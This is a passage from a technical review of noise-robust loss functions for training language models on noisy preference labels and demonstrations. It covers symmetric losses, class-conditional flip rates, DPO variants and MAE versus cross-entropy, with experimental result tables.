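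The symmetry theorem covers uniform noise, but the flip rates e+ and e- may differ, for instance because annotators favour whichever answer comes first. Nishimori and colleagues show that unequal flip rates make no difference for pairs. Let pi be the share of pairs in which the better answer comes first, and take a pair in which answer a is better than answer b.

1. With probability pi, the annotator sees a first. The true label is +1 and flips with probability e+.
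2. With probability 1 − pi, the annotator sees b first. The true label is −1 and flips with probability e-.
3. Swapping the answers reverses both the label and the sign of the score difference. In either order, a correct label therefore gives the loss l(r(a) − r(b)), and a wrong one gives l(r(b) − r(a)).

The expected loss thus depends only on the total probability of a wrong label, which is

pi e+ + (1 − pi) e-.

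In the paper's example, pi = 0.8, e+ = 0 and e- = 0.5, so the noise acts like uniform noise at a rate of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The symmetry theorem then applies even if no reward model has zero clean risk.

The proof holds only if pi is the same for every pair. Showing the answers in random order ensures this by making pi always one half. It also makes the true classes equally common, as peer loss requires.

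But random order does not help with the bias that Nishimori and colleagues use as motivation, in which an annotator favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's regardless of quality. Such an annotator mislabels only the pairs in which GPT-3.5 gave the better answer. If GPT-4's answer always comes first, pi is 1 for some pairs and 0 for others. If the order is random, the flip rate still depends on which system wrote the better answer. The noise is input-dependent in both cases, so the lemma does not cover it.

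### Why the order of the rewards is enough

A symmetric loss can show which answer is better but not by how much. For improving a language model, the order is enough in one sense. The model that best balances reward against the penalty multiplies the reference probability of each answer by

w(a) = e^(r(a)/beta) / Z,

where Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The average of w under the reference model is 1, so the change in average true reward equals the covariance, under the reference model, between the true reward and w. If r puts the answers in the right order, w is larger for better answers and the covariance is positive. The average true reward therefore rises.

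The size of the learned rewards still determines how far the model moves from the reference model. If beta is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to give three answers with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, its average true reward is 1. Learned rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 raise that average only to 1.07. Learned rewards of 0, 0.1 and 5 raise it to 1.98, but the penalty for moving so far from the reference reduces the model's score to 0.96, below the reference model's score of 1.

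Nishimori and colleagues prove that minimising any classification-calibrated loss ranks answers correctly if the better answer is preferred more than half the time and every pair of answers can occur. The result is asymptotic and, as they acknowledge, does not fully extend to finite data. It appears to cover the logistic loss on noisy labels too, since uniform noise at a rate below one half does not change which answer is usually preferred. But a reward model must represent every preference as a difference between two scores, and the preference frequencies in noisy labels generally do not fit that form.

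Suppose 30% of labels flip. An answer that is one point better than another then wins 59% of recorded comparisons, and one that is six points better wins 70%. The logistic loss converts these frequencies into score differences of 0.37 and 0.84. Answer A is six points better than a poor answer, and annotators compare it almost only with that answer. Answer B is five points better than the poor answer and is linked to it by a chain of five comparisons, each between answers one point apart. The logistic loss puts B 1.87 above the poor answer and A only 0.84 above it, although A is better. More data would not correct this, but the sigmoid loss gets the order right in the limit. A reward model is thus too limited to match the label frequencies, and robust losses have their clearest theoretical advantage in this situation.

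### Experiments with random flips

In a small test, Nishimori and colleagues trained a convolutional network to identify the larger of two handwritten digits, using 10,000 pairs and 100 epochs. With 20% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 86.8% for the ramp loss, 85.6% for the sigmoid loss and 73.9% for the logistic loss. The ramp and sigmoid losses were also slightly ahead with no flips, possibly because about 9% of the labels already favoured the smaller digit, since the Bradley-Terry model generated them with the digit as the reward. The unhinged loss reached only 77.7% without flips.

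They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from each of two data sets, Anthropic's and UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each new answer was more helpful than a reference answer. The table gives win rates averaged over ten rounds of sampling, with standard deviations mostly between 1 and 2 points. ROPO's loss is a weighted sum of the logistic and sigmoid losses, the same kind of mixture as symmetric cross-entropy.

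| Loss | Anthropic, no flips | Anthropic, 20% | Anthropic, 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| Robust DPO, true flip rate | 84.4% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| SymPO, ramp | 85.5% | 85.1% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 62.1% | 59.5% |
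| SymPO, sigmoid | 85.8% | 84.4% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss beats DPO throughout, by 1 to 3 points without flipped labels and by 3 to 5 points with 40% of labels flipped. MAE's usual underfitting does not appear. At the start of training the model equals the reference model, so every pair has a score difference of zero and a predicted probability of one half, where the MAE weight is largest.

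DPO loses only about 5 points at 40% flips, perhaps because a single epoch leaves little time to memorise wrong labels. Robust DPO does not improve on this, which is surprising given the earlier results. In the appendix, the robust DPO loss has a plus sign where Ray Chowdhury and colleagues have a minus, which would turn it into rescaled label smoothing. If the code also has the plus sign, this experiment did not test robust DPO. All the flips were uniform, so the experiments do not test the class-conditional case.

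### When errors depend on the pair

Annotators probably make more mistakes when two answers are similar in quality, and Nishimori and colleagues name this as a limitation of their theory. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates such errors in a related task, judging which of two preferences is stronger, and reports that its methods are robust to them.

Label noise that is higher when two answers are closer in quality should do limited harm to a symmetric loss. Pairs with noisier labels count for less in training, and misranking two nearly equal answers reduces reward only slightly. Errors that depend on something else, such as answer length, are more dangerous because they can affect pairs with a large difference in quality.

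Xu and colleagues simulated such errors by computing a flip probability for each pair from features of the answers, including length, and reversing the label whenever that probability exceeded 0.8. Every pair above this threshold therefore had a wrong label, even when only 20% of all labels were wrong. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, learns to predict each pair's flip rate from its features and uses that rate in a forward correction. The table gives accuracy on clean test pairs from UltraFeedback, where guessing would score 50%.

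| Method | Pythia-1B, no flips | Pythia-1B, 20% | Pythia-1B, 40% | Llama-3.1-8B, 20% | Llama-3.1-8B, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| ROPO | 70.8% | 58.9% | 54.1% | 75.8% | 66.6% |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 78.8% | 78.9% |

With 40% of labels flipped, ROPO's partly sigmoid loss is only about 2 points better than DPO. Xu and colleagues did not test SymPO, but its guarantee would not cover pairs whose labels are always wrong. Flipping-aware DPO succeeds because it estimates the noise. The simulation also suits it, because the flips follow the same kind of formula that it fits, although it had only the length features as input. Its 2-point lead without added flips is better evidence that it helps with real annotation errors.

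Several methods from 2026 also treat pairs individually instead of applying one loss to all of them. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a weight for each pair, *PLC-DPO* (2026) corrects suspect labels, and *PORT* (2026) reweights individual tokens (words or word fragments). Which approach is better remains an open theoretical question. The guarantees that *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) proves for DPO and similar methods depend on the noise rate, and the paper leaves the comparison with noise-robust losses to future work.

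### Imitating demonstrations

In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to reproduce written answers one token at a time. Each token is a classification problem with the whole vocabulary as the classes, and the standard loss is CE. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compare it with other losses using 8 base models and 27 benchmarks. Their family is

(1 − p^a)/a,

where p is the probability that the model gives the demonstrated token. This is GCE with a in place of q, although the paper does not cite GCE. At a = 1 it is 1 − p, or MAE. The paper calls this objective −p, which differs only by a constant.

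They also try values of a above 1, which GCE excludes. The sample weight is p^a (1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.91 when a = 10. A token with p = 0.5 then has about 1% of the peak weight, so the model learns almost entirely from tokens to which it already assigns high probability.

Whether this helps depends on the base model. The table gives the average probability of the demonstrated tokens before training, then the average test score. In the puzzles, a model must read words drawn as large letters made of text characters, and the score is the share of exact answers.

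| Task | Base model | Starting p | Untrained | CE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.80 | 15.0% | 17.0% | 32.8% |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2% | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 27.6% | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| Medicine | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 21.9% | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0% | 35.2% | 0% |
| Puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0% | 1.3% | 0% |

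In mathematics, accuracy rose as *a* increased to about 1, then stayed level up to 10. On the puzzles, accuracy was highest at *a* = 0.1 and fell quickly as *a* approached 1.

The puzzle results are another case of MAE underfitting because its initial weights are small. At p = 0.01, a token has the same tiny MAE weight as an example in an untrained network with 100 classes. At p = 0.8, the weight is 0.20 under CE and 0.16 under MAE, so MAE loses little speed. A vocabulary has far more classes than CIFAR-100, but this does not matter if pretraining has already made the right tokens likely. Underfitting can also be partial. After training on seven languages the base models barely knew, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 7.1% to 11.5% with MAE and to 16.1% with CE.

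For strong base models, unlikely tokens appear to cause CE's poor results. Ignoring tokens with p below 0.2 raised CE's result from 22.7% to 38.2% for the larger mathematics model, slightly above MAE's. This resembles truncated GCE with a lower threshold. Li and colleagues describe the unlikely tokens as mostly noise, but such tokens are not necessarily mistakes, because a correct solution can take many forms and unusual wording also has a low probability.

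Part of MAE's lead in mathematics may come from the test procedure. In the mathematics tests, the models sampled each token from their predicted probabilities. MAE pushes those probabilities towards a single token, which makes random errors less likely. In the medical and puzzle tests, where MAE has no clear lead, the models always chose the most likely token. MAE also led on programming tasks, but by a smaller margin (77.8% to 74.7%).

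The same caution applies to the effect of model size. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on general instructions, the MAE version won 41% of comparisons with the CE version at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 58% at 14 billion. They also lowered the learning rate from 5 × 10^(−5) for the smallest model to 10^(−6) for the largest, although they present the comparison as one in which only the size changes.

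One experiment added wrong labels directly to OpenBookQA, a set of school-level science questions. With clean labels, Qwen2.5-14B reached 95.0% accuracy with CE and 93.4% with MAE. With noisy labels, CE fell to 27.0% and MAE only to 91.6%. Li and colleagues describe the noise as small but don't give a rate. CE's fall almost to the level of guessing after one epoch is far more than small random noise would normally cause, so the result is hard to interpret.

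They suggest choosing the loss by measuring the probability the model initially assigns to the demonstrated tokens, which requires no noise rate. However, a high probability does not prove that the model knows the answer because, as they note, a model can be confident and wrong. MAE would then give little weight to the demonstrations that could correct it.
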